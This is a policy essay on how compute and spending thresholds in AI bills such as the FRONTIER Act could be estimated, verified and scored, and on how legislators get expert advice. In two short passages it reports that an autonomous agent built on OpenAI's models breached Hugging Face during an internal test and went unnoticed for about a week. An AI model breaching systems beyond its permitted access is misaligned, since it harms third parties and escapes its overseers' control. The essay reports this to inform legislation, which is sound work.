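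Other parts of the EU's rules might reduce this problem. The Commission generally treats later work by the same developer as part of the original model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. It might therefore treat a student and its teacher as one model, although the guidelines don't settle this for a student with a large training run of its own. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

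The forum and the Commission have a reasonable case for leaving out discarded runs. The forum argues that a discarded branch contributes nothing explicit to the final model, and the Commission similarly excludes computation that helped only by teaching the developer's staff something. This makes sense if the compute total is meant to indicate what the model can do, but less sense for a spending threshold, because the company paid for the discarded runs too. A law with both a compute threshold and a spending threshold could use a different rule for each.

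The forum's proposal to report only the best variant of a model is more worrying. The developer could use its own evaluation to choose that variant. A version with extra training in biology might do worse on a general test but be the one a regulator most needs to know about.

The Commission's one-third rule avoids regulating every small change a company makes to another developer's model. A company that adapted the hypothetical 4.1 × 10²⁵ model would take on duties once it used about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations of its own. If it couldn't find out or estimate the original total, the limit would be a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The first developer's secrecy would cut the second developer's limit to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

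Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from general data. They pointed out in 2024 that fine-tuning, the training that follows, usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting after each round would be impractical.

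The practical objection still holds, but the share left out is no longer always small. Erben and colleagues put later training at about 20 per cent of the total for DeepSeek's R1. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total when the EU drafted its law, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and extra training in reasoning.

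The tolerances in the table cover different kinds of error. The forum's 5 per cent covers shortcuts in the arithmetic, such as ignoring minor parts of the model. The Commission's 30 per cent covers the whole estimate, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁵ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁶. A margin that wide is probably realistic before training starts, but once training is over the developer has logs, and a regulator could reasonably ask for a closer figure.

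### Who could check a developer's count

The developer makes the first count and has a reason to prefer a low one. A regulator that receives both a hardware estimate and a model estimate can at least check whether they agree, as V3's chip-hours did with its model estimate. But this check would not reveal that a developer had left its teacher model's compute out of both.

Cloud companies could provide a more independent check because they have records of their customers' workloads. Heim and Koessler think these companies could verify compute use without revealing a developer's technical secrets. In the invented example, a cloud company could confirm that its customer used 20,000 chips for 60 days, but it would have no record of a teacher model that the customer had trained elsewhere. If a developer uses its own data centres, there is no cloud company to verify its compute use.

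Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters. At the same utilisation, the hypothetical company's 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. The register would show that the company could have passed the threshold, though it might have spent those months serving customers instead.

Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A distilled model might stand out this way, but so might one trained with a more efficient method. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, because employees would know which explanation was true.

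These checks depend on legal powers that regulators may not have. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets the EU demand data from cloud companies, and those companies may resist, citing client confidentiality. The researchers doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the outside auditors and licensed verifiers would be natural candidates to check a company's compute count, since they would already be examining the company. But a company that reported 9 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest model would not be a frontier developer by its own count, so it would presumably have no auditor or verifier to question the number. Someone else, most likely the Commerce Department, would need the power to examine companies that report totals just below the threshold.

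## Whether compute and cost estimates could work like a budget score

Suppose the Commerce Department had that power and every developer reported its total honestly. A legislature's analysts could then tell members which models a bill covers today and, with less confidence, how many it would cover in a few years. That would be useful, but CBO does more for a spending bill.

Parts of a compute score have been proposed, but nobody appears to have proposed the whole scheme, with a scorer, a baseline and a place in the rules of the House. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the seven counting principles and borrows openly from financial accounting, comparing a developer's estimate of a missing figure to the fair value of an asset. But the itemised reports it calls for would describe a developer's models, not a bill, and it takes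 no position on where thresholds should lie or what duties should follow. CCIA wants official scores to count the gains it forecasts from preemption, but those gains are all in dollars. Comparing a compute score with CBO's work therefore requires extending these partial proposals.

### Seven features of a score

| Feature | CBO's cost estimate | A compute and cost estimate for an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
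| Common unit | Dollars | Operations for models, dollars for companies |
| Agreed baseline | CBO's projection under current law | None yet |
| Fixed window | Usually five or ten years | Possible, at perhaps three years |
| Published conventions | Long established | Several sets, which disagree |
| Independent scorer | CBO | Possible, but developers hold the figures |
| Consequence in procedure | Objections on the floor to some bills | None, unless Congress creates one |
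| Later check against outcomes | Records of spending and revenue | Possible for coverage, very hard for risk |

The unit is probably the weakest part of the analogy, though it looks like the strongest. A budget committee can add the dollars in a farm bill to the dollars in a defence bill, and the total matters because the government has to tax or borrow to pay it. But if one bill covers models above 10²⁶ operations and another covers models above 10²⁵, the sum of those thresholds is meaningless. A law that reaches twice as much computation isn't twice as expensive or twice as protective. Compute describes a bill's reach, but the bill's costs are still measured in dollars and its benefits in something else, such as a lower chance of a disaster.

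A baseline would forecast how many models and companies will pass a given threshold if the law stays the same. An office could produce such a forecast, but not one that covers ten years. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold every year for a decade, what takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹, which a single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed could do in nine weeks. An official forecast should not include such a number. A three-year forecast is easier to defend, and it matches the 36-month period the FRONTIER Act uses to measure a company's revenue and spending.

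Differing conventions are a smaller obstacle. The industry, the European Commission, and Casper and colleagues disagree about how to treat teacher models and discarded runs, but a scoring office could choose one set of rules, publish it and apply it to every bill. Members need bills to be treated consistently more than they need perfect rules.

A support agency could do the calculations independently, but the FRONTIER Act would not provide the data. The bill's coverage depends on developers' computation, revenue and AI spending, but it doesn't expressly require them to report any of the three. The report they must publish on each model covers matters such as languages, intended uses and risk assessments. The registration statement for large developers covers owners, offices and contact details. The Under Secretary might be able to add compute and spending through regulations, and Congress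 could add them to the required contents of both documents. Without these figures, an analyst would depend on outside estimates, or on figures from companies and trade groups with a stake in the result.

Budget procedure is harder to copy because most budget objections compare a number with a limit, and there is no limit on how many models a law may cover. The House could instead require a published coverage statement before any bill regulating frontier developers reaches the floor, similar to the existing rule on CBO's mandate statements.

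Part of the estimate could be checked later. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered large developers, so anyone could compare a forecast for that tier with the list about a year after enactment. Forecasts for the lowest tier would be harder to check because developers in it would not register. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would also send Congress a yearly summary of safety incidents. But a year without a catastrophe would not show that the law had prevented one, because most years would probably have passed without one anyway.

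### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to foundation models. The U.S. House text defines these as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

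A start-up might download a free model whose original training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tune it with another 10²². The modified model would be above the 10²⁶ threshold because the count includes the original training. It is less clear whether the start-up has "trained" that model, which would make it a frontier developer. The definition of a developer could require the company itself to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, or only require the finished model's total to exceed that number.

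The difference could be large, since the July bill has no revenue test for the lowest tier. Under the broader reading, every small company that adapts and releases a large open model would take on that tier's reporting duties. Congressman Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". His description is plausible for the upper tiers under either reading, but it is plausible for the lowest tier only under the narrow reading. CBO's analysts would have to choose a reading and explain their choice.

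Distillation raises the opposite problem. The definition doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data. The word "includes" may leave room for a regulator to add them, but as written, the bill would probably leave the distillation loophole open. The drafters clearly knew about the technique, because an emergency order against one model would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. They could reuse that language in the coverage test if they wanted the same protection there.

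The spending test is clearer. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" on AI development, regardless of how a company accounts for them. A company that buys $600 million of chips for training therefore can't lower the figure by spreading the price over several years. The text doesn't explain how to divide the price when the chips are also used to serve customers.

Spending on security and evaluation counts too, although Casper and colleagues would exclude purely protective work. Under the bill, a company that had spent $990 million over three years would become a large developer if it bought a $20 million security upgrade. The bill therefore gives companies a small reason to leave their models unprotected to avoid an audit, though few would do so.

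### A sketch of the estimate

California's frontier law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶. A legal commentary on JD Supra cites a projection that, if trends continue, around 30 models may exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An estimate for the FRONTIER Act could start from those figures. Cells are blank where there appears to be no good public figure.

| | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
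|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ operations | About 30 | More than 200 |
| If the threshold were 4 × 10²⁶ | About 16 | More than 100 |
| If the threshold were 2.5 × 10²⁵ | About 56 | More than 370 |
| Frontier developers | | |
| Large frontier developers | | |
| Very large frontier developers | | |
| Federal cost per year | | |
| Private cost per year | | |

The second and third rows are rough calculations. Growth from 30 models to 200 in three years is about 1.9-fold a year. Heim and Koessler report that the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If models near the threshold follow the same trend, quadrupling the threshold means each count is reached a year later, and dividing it by four means each is reached a year earlier. The estimate for the lower threshold is less certain, because smaller developers may not keep pace with the frontier.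 The projection may also include foreign models that aren't offered in the United States, which the bill might not cover.

Even so, the numbers give some idea of the workload. Going from 30 models to 200 means an average of about 57 new ones a year, and covered developers would have to publish a report for each one they released. A handful of companies could produce that many models, so Franklin's description and the projection may both be right.

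No public list matches companies to their compute totals and three years of AI spending, so the three rows for developers stay empty. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies the June draft would have covered, but it doesn't give a full count, and the June draft used a different test.

The federal cost depends on how many staff the Under Secretary would need. These staff would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license verifiers, review every incident report from a developer, settle disputes over redactions and keep the register. The bill sets no staffing level and authorises no sum. At the roughly $390,000 a year that CBO assumed for each export-control expert, 50 people would cost about $20 million a year and 200 people about $78 million. Registration fees would cover only the cost of running the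 register. GAO's yearly report on verifiers would add an expense, probably a small one.

Without a price for a verifier's report, an estimate could count the private work but could not honestly put a cost on it. Each year, every very large developer would receive at least two verifier's reports and one compliance audit, and would normally send the government four summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. After each verifier's report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge the explanation. If five companies were in this tier, the yearly minimum would be ten verifier's reports, five audits and about 20 summaries.

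### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

computation needed = 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ

| Years from now | Falls threefold a year | Falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

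In about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster rate, developers could match a model that only just qualifies today while using less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. On chips like those of the hypothetical company in the last section, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Two years later, at the same rental price, an equal model would cost about $15 million at the slower rate or $4 million at the faster rate. Many start-ups could raise that much, and none of them would be frontier developers under the bill.

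The threefold and sixfold rates are assumptions, and after three years their results differ by a factor of eight. Researchers infer the rate from how much computation older and newer models needed to reach the same score, so the estimate depends on the test and on whether better data and later training count as efficiency. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At threefold a year, that equals between one and a half and almost three years of progress. A forecast of when a cheap model becomes dangerous could be badly wrong if its rate left those changes out.

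The threshold can also become too broad over time. As chips get cheaper and training runs grow, more companies pass 10²⁶, including some that can less easily afford the duties. Heim and Koessler would consider lowering a threshold as training becomes more efficient, but raising it if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk. Society may also adapt. If hospitals and banks had better defences by 2029, an ability that was alarming in 2026 might no longer justify an audit.

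Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator can only raise the thresholds, and must give at least 180 days' notice. Biometric Update describes an earlier bill under which the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a middle course, in which Congress would put a general definition in the statute and let an agency issue, and later update, a more technical one.

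The middle course seems best for safety, but it would make a bill harder to score. An estimate that a bill covers 30 models could be wrong within a year if the agency changed the definition. Publishing the count at several thresholds, as in the sketch above, would reduce the problem, because members could see roughly how a later change would affect the count before they gave an agency the power to make it.

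### Compute as a proxy for risk

In 2024 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises some relevant challenges but "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for. They concede much of her case, acknowledging that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, while some trained with much less, such as a small model built to design proteins, could be dangerous.

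They defend compute as a first filter. More training computation tends to reduce a model's prediction error, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. A more able model can do more harm if somebody misuses it, and more people will rely on it, so a failure would affect more of them. Each of these steps is a correlation, so the link between compute and harm is weaker than any single step.

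Compute also has practical advantages over better proxies. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud company can help verify it, and a threshold based on it exempts companies that could never afford a large training run. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results, not the compute total, would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

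Casper and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they call thresholds practical but technically challenging. They also quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Once a law depends on a number, companies look for ways to keep the number low without giving up what it used to measure. This weakens one of Heim and Koessler's arguments, that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a model trained with less compute will be less capable. They say this holds for a given architecture and training method, but distillation changes the method.

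The filter argument is persuasive for deciding which companies to examine. After a false alarm, a company has to produce some reports and tests, while a missed model may get no outside examination, so a fairly low threshold with light duties makes sense. The argument is much weaker for a score. Members would want a score to measure how much risk a bill removes, and neither side of the dispute thinks a compute total can do that. Hooker's criticism therefore weakens the case for a compute score more than the case for a threshold in a law.

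Two changes in how models work have also strengthened her case since 2024. The first is reasoning at run time. Many current models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when they write more. A dense model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000, but the compute used to train it is the same in both cases. A customer who pays for the longer answer may therefore get a noticeably more capable system without any change in the model's legal status.

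Reinforcement learning has also taken a larger share of training. The FRONTIER Act is probably right to count it, but one of Heim and Koessler's objections still applies to how the total is interpreted. The scaling laws described pre-training and gave no basis for adding later training to it. Two models trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations each would have quite different abilities if one used them almost entirely on general data and the other largely on practising mathematics and programming.

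Counting later training also means a model can become a frontier model after its release. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning over the next six months, the model crosses the threshold partway through an update. The developer therefore has to keep a running count to know when the law applies.

Evidence on how well compute still tracks ability is hardest to get for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers generally don't publish training compute totals. Few have publicly disclosed passing 10²⁶, according to the JD Supra commentary. Outsiders can estimate the totals, but estimates based partly on a model's performance can't show that compute predicts performance. Mandatory reporting of compute would help settle the dispute, even if Congress later chose a different threshold.

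### Revenue, spending and tested capability

Revenue is the easiest alternative to check, because auditors and tax authorities already look at it. It measures how well a company can bear the cost of regulation, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do. Revenue also comes only after a model is on sale, which matters for the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system has no revenue from the previous year, so unless a regulator treated it as a continuation of an older product, even the most advanced model on the market would be outside the law for its first months on sale.

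Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. A compute test can apply as soon as training begins, whether or not the company sells the model.

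Another weakness of the $100 million test is that a fixed dollar threshold for a training run becomes outdated faster than a fixed compute threshold when prices are falling. At the hypothetical company's speed, $100 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations at $4 per chip-hour and 7.2 × 10²⁵ at $2, so halving the price of computation would let a developer use twice as many operations before the law applied. Better training methods would meanwhile let developers achieve more with each operation.

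A threshold based on total research spending, which the FRONTIER Act uses for its upper tiers, is harder to avoid with a single new training method because the total includes experiments, data and failed runs. Casper and colleagues point out that the cost of services bought from another company is also easy to audit, even when the computation behind them is unknown. But a spending threshold identifies large organisations rather than dangerous models. At $2 per chip-hour, a company could pay for about seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations before it reached $1 billion. If it kept its other costs low, it would have to publish reports on its models but would not have to write a safety plan or hire an auditor.

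Tested capability is much closer to what members care about. A law could apply to any model that gives a certain amount of help with making a pathogen, regardless of how the developer trained it or what it cost. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is the better proxy but don't think it can serve as the first filter, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, since a model that fails when asked a simple question may succeed with better tools and more time to reason.

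One compromise, called effective compute, adjusts a training total for improvements in method. If methods improve threefold over the next year, a model trained then with 4 × 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and a threshold of 10²⁶ covers it. If they improve only twofold, the figure is 8 × 10²⁵ and the model is exempt. In principle, the adjustment keeps the threshold from becoming outdated, but a company's legal duties would then depend on a rate that researchers can't measure well, which would be hard to defend in court.

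The FRONTIER Act combines several of these measures. It uses compute to decide what it covers, money to set the tiers, and outside verifiers to judge the largest companies. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this kind of verification, argues that a fixed test in the statute would soon be out of date and that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes. The argument is sound, but this approach would make scoring harder, because two verifiers could use different tests and reach conclusions that nobody could compare. Congress could ask every verifier to run a common set of tests as well as its own, which would give a scoring office comparable results from year to year. Developers would soon start training for the common set, so somebody would have to keep replacing it.

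## The case for relying on expertise outside the legislature

Anyone replacing those tests would have to test AI models as their regular work, which Congress's support agencies don't do. A testing team needs computing power, developers' cooperation, and specialists whom AI companies pay far more than any legislature does. It also needs the practice that comes from examining many models. A congressional team would compete with existing teams for the same few specialists, then give those it hired less testing to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the states, which it suggests could use the federal government's AI testers for standardised risk evaluations.

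A legislator who takes outside advice also has to ask who employs the adviser, because the employer may be able to stop the advice.

### Government evaluators

CAISI tests AI models before their release. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, which created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Until this year it also published some of its results. In November 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek with leading American ones and considered what they could mean for national security. A member deciding how to vote on chip exports could read that comparison without having to request it. CRS and GAO would have struggled to run the tests behind it.

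Congress has never put the centre into law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Obernolte as saying in January that it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The House Science Committee has since approved his bill, H.R. 9363, by 29 votes to 0.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the centre's director and let developers choose whether to submit their models. The director could publish an evaluation but would not have to. Anything a company supplied would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities.

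These terms would probably encourage companies to cooperate, but they would also limit what the government could do with the results. Suppose a company gave the centre records showing that its new model could help someone design a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on such a model, but under H.R. 9363 the Secretary apparently could not base a suspension on those records.

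The Secretary would send two congressional committees a yearly report on the centre's budget and goals, its staff shortages, and new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but the bill provides no similar channel to Congress, and no committee could order an evaluation. The centre would be much more useful to legislators if the bill also required it to answer committees' questions and share evaluations with them, in private if necessary.

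The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. That would pay for about 51 people at $390,000 each, the figure CBO assumed for export-control experts. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed.

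He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 technical experts, whom the Secretary could pay up to the vice president's salary. The cap applies to appointments "under this subsection", which also covers the centre's ordinary staff, so a strict reader might conclude that the centre could have only 15 people in total. Legislative staff can catch a problem like that without testing any models.

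The centre's recent history is the best argument against relying on it. In April the White House asked a new director, who had worked at Anthropic, to resign days into the job. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on testing. The centre continued to test models for the government's own use.

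In the autumn, the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two former officials who in November described an informal arrangement under which the centre's staff report to the White House. The centre still had no permanent head.

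Congress needs findings that the administration can't withhold, because it has to judge the administration's decisions about AI as well as the companies'. There are still good reasons not to publish a test that shows how to carry out a cyberattack, and some people see an advantage in having a centre close to the president, because it may get more attention and money.

A dispute over access to advanced models shows the difficulty. The administration had made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter in which five senators asked administration officials to explain their policy on such limits. If the centre's tests contributed to the decision to suspend access, the senators needed to see them, but the same administration had stopped the centre from publishing.

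Britain's AI Security Institute also belongs to the executive, and it answers to ministers, not to Parliament. Its yearly budget is about eight times CAISI's, and the government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could hire leading specialists. This arrangement fits the British system better than the American one, because civil servants in a parliamentary system develop more of the policy, as Transformer points out, while Congress has to write the laws itself. Still, an opposition MP who doubted the government's account of a model would have much the same problem as an American senator.

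### Expert panels

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three people to lead a study of how the state should govern generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished in June. The study took about nine months, roughly half the time GAO spent on its generative AI assessment.

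In their report, Bommasani and colleagues take no side on any bill but give specific advice on thresholds. They recommend basing the threshold on the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt small companies, while one that wants to prevent misuse could rely on tests of what a model can do. A legislature worried that a whole economy will depend on one model could set the threshold by number of users. The EU already does so for online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users.

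They agree with Heim and Koessler that training compute works best as a first filter, and advise against using it alone. They also warn against general measures of company size, because a small laboratory can build a risky model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act largely avoid the second problem by requiring high spending on AI as well as high revenue.

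Some of the advice points to weaknesses in the FRONTIER Act. An earlier New York AI law let companies decide whether it covered them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research suggesting that such laws can fail because so many companies decide they are exempt. The bill's lowest tier could have the same problem, because developers would count their own compute. The report also recommends letting governments replace a measure that stops working, which the bill would not allow because its power to change thresholds only covers raising them.

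The report is less helpful on cost, because it gives no figure for an AI scheme in California. It lists low cost among the advantages of incident reporting, but it also cites an estimate that a comparable federal scheme for cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years. It says the benefits of that federal scheme probably far exceed its cost.

Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the report came out. The law requires developers to publish safety plans, protects whistleblowers and sets up incident reporting, all of which the report supports. This overlap doesn't prove that the report produced those provisions, because Illinois and New York were already considering bills with published safety plans and yearly outside audits, as the report mentions. California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53, even though Bommasani and colleagues call outside evaluation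 "essential". The report may have mattered most to Newsom. He had vetoed one AI safety bill, and advice from people he had chosen probably made it easier to sign another.

The panel served the governor and set its scope by what it understood the governor to want. It left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. A legislator who cared about either could submit a comment but could not require the panel to add a chapter.

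Panels also stop meeting. The National AI Advisory Committee, outside experts who advise the federal government, had not held a public meeting in the first year of Trump's second term, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. A Senate bill from February 2026 still builds on the committee's recommendations, and so does the California report's chapter on incident reporting, some of whose authors had helped write those recommendations. But a panel that doesn't meet can't assess whether its advice applies to a model released last month. The EU's AI Act addresses this by creating a standing scientific panel, which can alert the regulator to a dangerous model that falls below the legal thresholds.

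### Fellowships

A fellow can work in the member's own office and answer that kind of question the same day. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship sends specialists to Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) instead runs a fellowship for conservatives that trains mid-career staff who already work there. Samuel Hammond, FAI's director of AI policy, thinks technical talent is scarce everywhere in Congress but "especially on the right".

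Hammond describes congressional aides who come to him saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI. That's all the direction I've gotten." A published assessment is little use to an aide who doesn't yet have a question. A fellow could explain that "something on AI" might mean audits, chip exports or chatbots for children, and tell her which of these the member's committee can act on.

The member directs a placed fellow's daily work, but an outside organisation chooses the fellow and often pays for the post. Transformer reports criticism that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry, but it names no critics and gives no example of a fellow who slanted advice, so the complaint is hard to assess. The links can be open, though. FAI also helps run a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Those trips may well be informative,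 but the policymakers would learn more if they also met the companies' critics.

The Senate bill that draws on the advisory committee's work would require oversight and audits of temporary fellows in the federal AI workforce, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Congress could apply a similar rule to its own offices, starting with a public list of who pays each fellow.

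### The companies themselves

AI companies know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how much computation they used and which safety tests went badly. A legislature would write worse laws if it refused to listen to them. They are also easy to reach, because they already lobby heavily. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying last year, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Not all of that $48.5 million went on AI, but the total is slightly more than OTA's final budget in today's money and almost five times what CAISI gets.

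A company's briefing can be accurate and still mislead, because the company chooses what to include and may not yet know about every incident. In September ten House members, among them Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to the chamber's leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they also criticised the companies' testing. They pointed out that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had breached Hugging Face.

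The companies have promoted independent evaluation firms as a check on their work. But a company that hires an evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees or end the arrangement, so these firms can't fully replace a government tester. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester, since security agencies might be quicker to delay a release. Its advice may still be sound, but members should know about this interest before following it.

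### Why Congress doesn't hire its own experts

Kevin Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do some good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress depends on the private sector for this expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

The usual answer is to raise pay. Britain's exemption shows that a government can at least narrow the pay gap with industry. H.R. 9363 would create a similar exemption for a few people at the Commerce Department, and Congress could create one for its own staff. Kosar also accepts that Congress would not get the leading AI experts, but he thinks it could get people who know far more about AI than the average legislator, which is enough for much of the work.

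The political risk of asking for more staff also helps explain why Congress hasn't hired these people, but it isn't a reason to think hiring them would be a mistake.

The most convincing argument for relying on outside expertise is that hiring an engineer would not give Congress a testing laboratory or access to unreleased models, so Congress will probably have to leave most testing to others. It still needs people who can question the results. When a member hears that a model passed 95 per cent of its safety tests, somebody needs to ask what the testers counted as a pass. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would count a success even if the agent had made a serious mistake along the way.

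That person would need technical training and time to read, but not a laboratory. Giving one such specialist to each of the eight House committees that might have handled the June draft would cost about $3 million a year, at CBO's $390,000 per person. That is half of what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying last year.

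## Whether legislators use the analysis they receive

Congress could easily afford $3 million for eight specialists, and sceptics think it hasn't funded them because members don't want them. On this view, members vote with their party and constituents, and quote experts mostly to defend positions they already hold. Even if a new technology office wrote excellent studies of compute thresholds, the members who quoted them would mostly be those who had already chosen a threshold.

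Political scientists have doubted Congress's ability to do policy analysis since at least 1976, when Charles Jones published "Why Congress Can't Do Policy Analysis (or words to that effect)". Patashnik and Peck explain the reasoning in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?* (2014), although they think it goes too far. Members want to be re-elected, and voters reward popular positions and visible local benefits more than efficient laws. A member whose district depends on oil has little use for a study showing that oil subsidies are wasteful. Good evidence suggests that American doctors perform many unnecessary procedures, but Congress has hesitated to act on it for fear of angering doctors and older voters, who live in every district.

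In April 2013, Patashnik and Peck surveyed 449 professional policy analysts in the Washington area, and 162 replied. Of those who replied, 84 per cent thought congressional leaders usually know what they want to do and use experts' recommendations to add legitimacy. Only 4 per cent thought leaders often look to experts for guidance. The survey also described an imaginary journal article showing that a federal transport programme wasted money. Nearly half the respondents were at least somewhat confident that the responsible committee chairs would hear about it, but only 4 per cent were that confident that Congress would seriously try to replace the programme.

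Only 6 per cent of respondents called a lack of information an extremely important reason for Congress's failures, compared with 71 per cent for partisan polarisation and 55 per cent for members' concern with re-election. If they are right, Congress already has enough information, which weakens the case for a new office of analysts.

These are only opinions about Congress, though. About three-quarters of the respondents leaned left, most worked for universities or think tanks, and people who write analysis for a living may be quick to feel ignored.

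### To decide, to understand and to justify

The sceptics' case also depends on what counts as use. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues call them instrumental, conceptual and tactical.

Instrumental use means that analysis helps someone decide. A member might learn that the FRONTIER Act's threshold would miss many distilled models and rewrite the definition. Conceptual use changes how someone understands a problem. An aide who thought AI risk depended mainly on model size might learn how much running time can affect what a model does, and ask better questions about later AI bills. Tactical use means justifying a position, as when a senator who already opposes a bill quotes its estimated cost.

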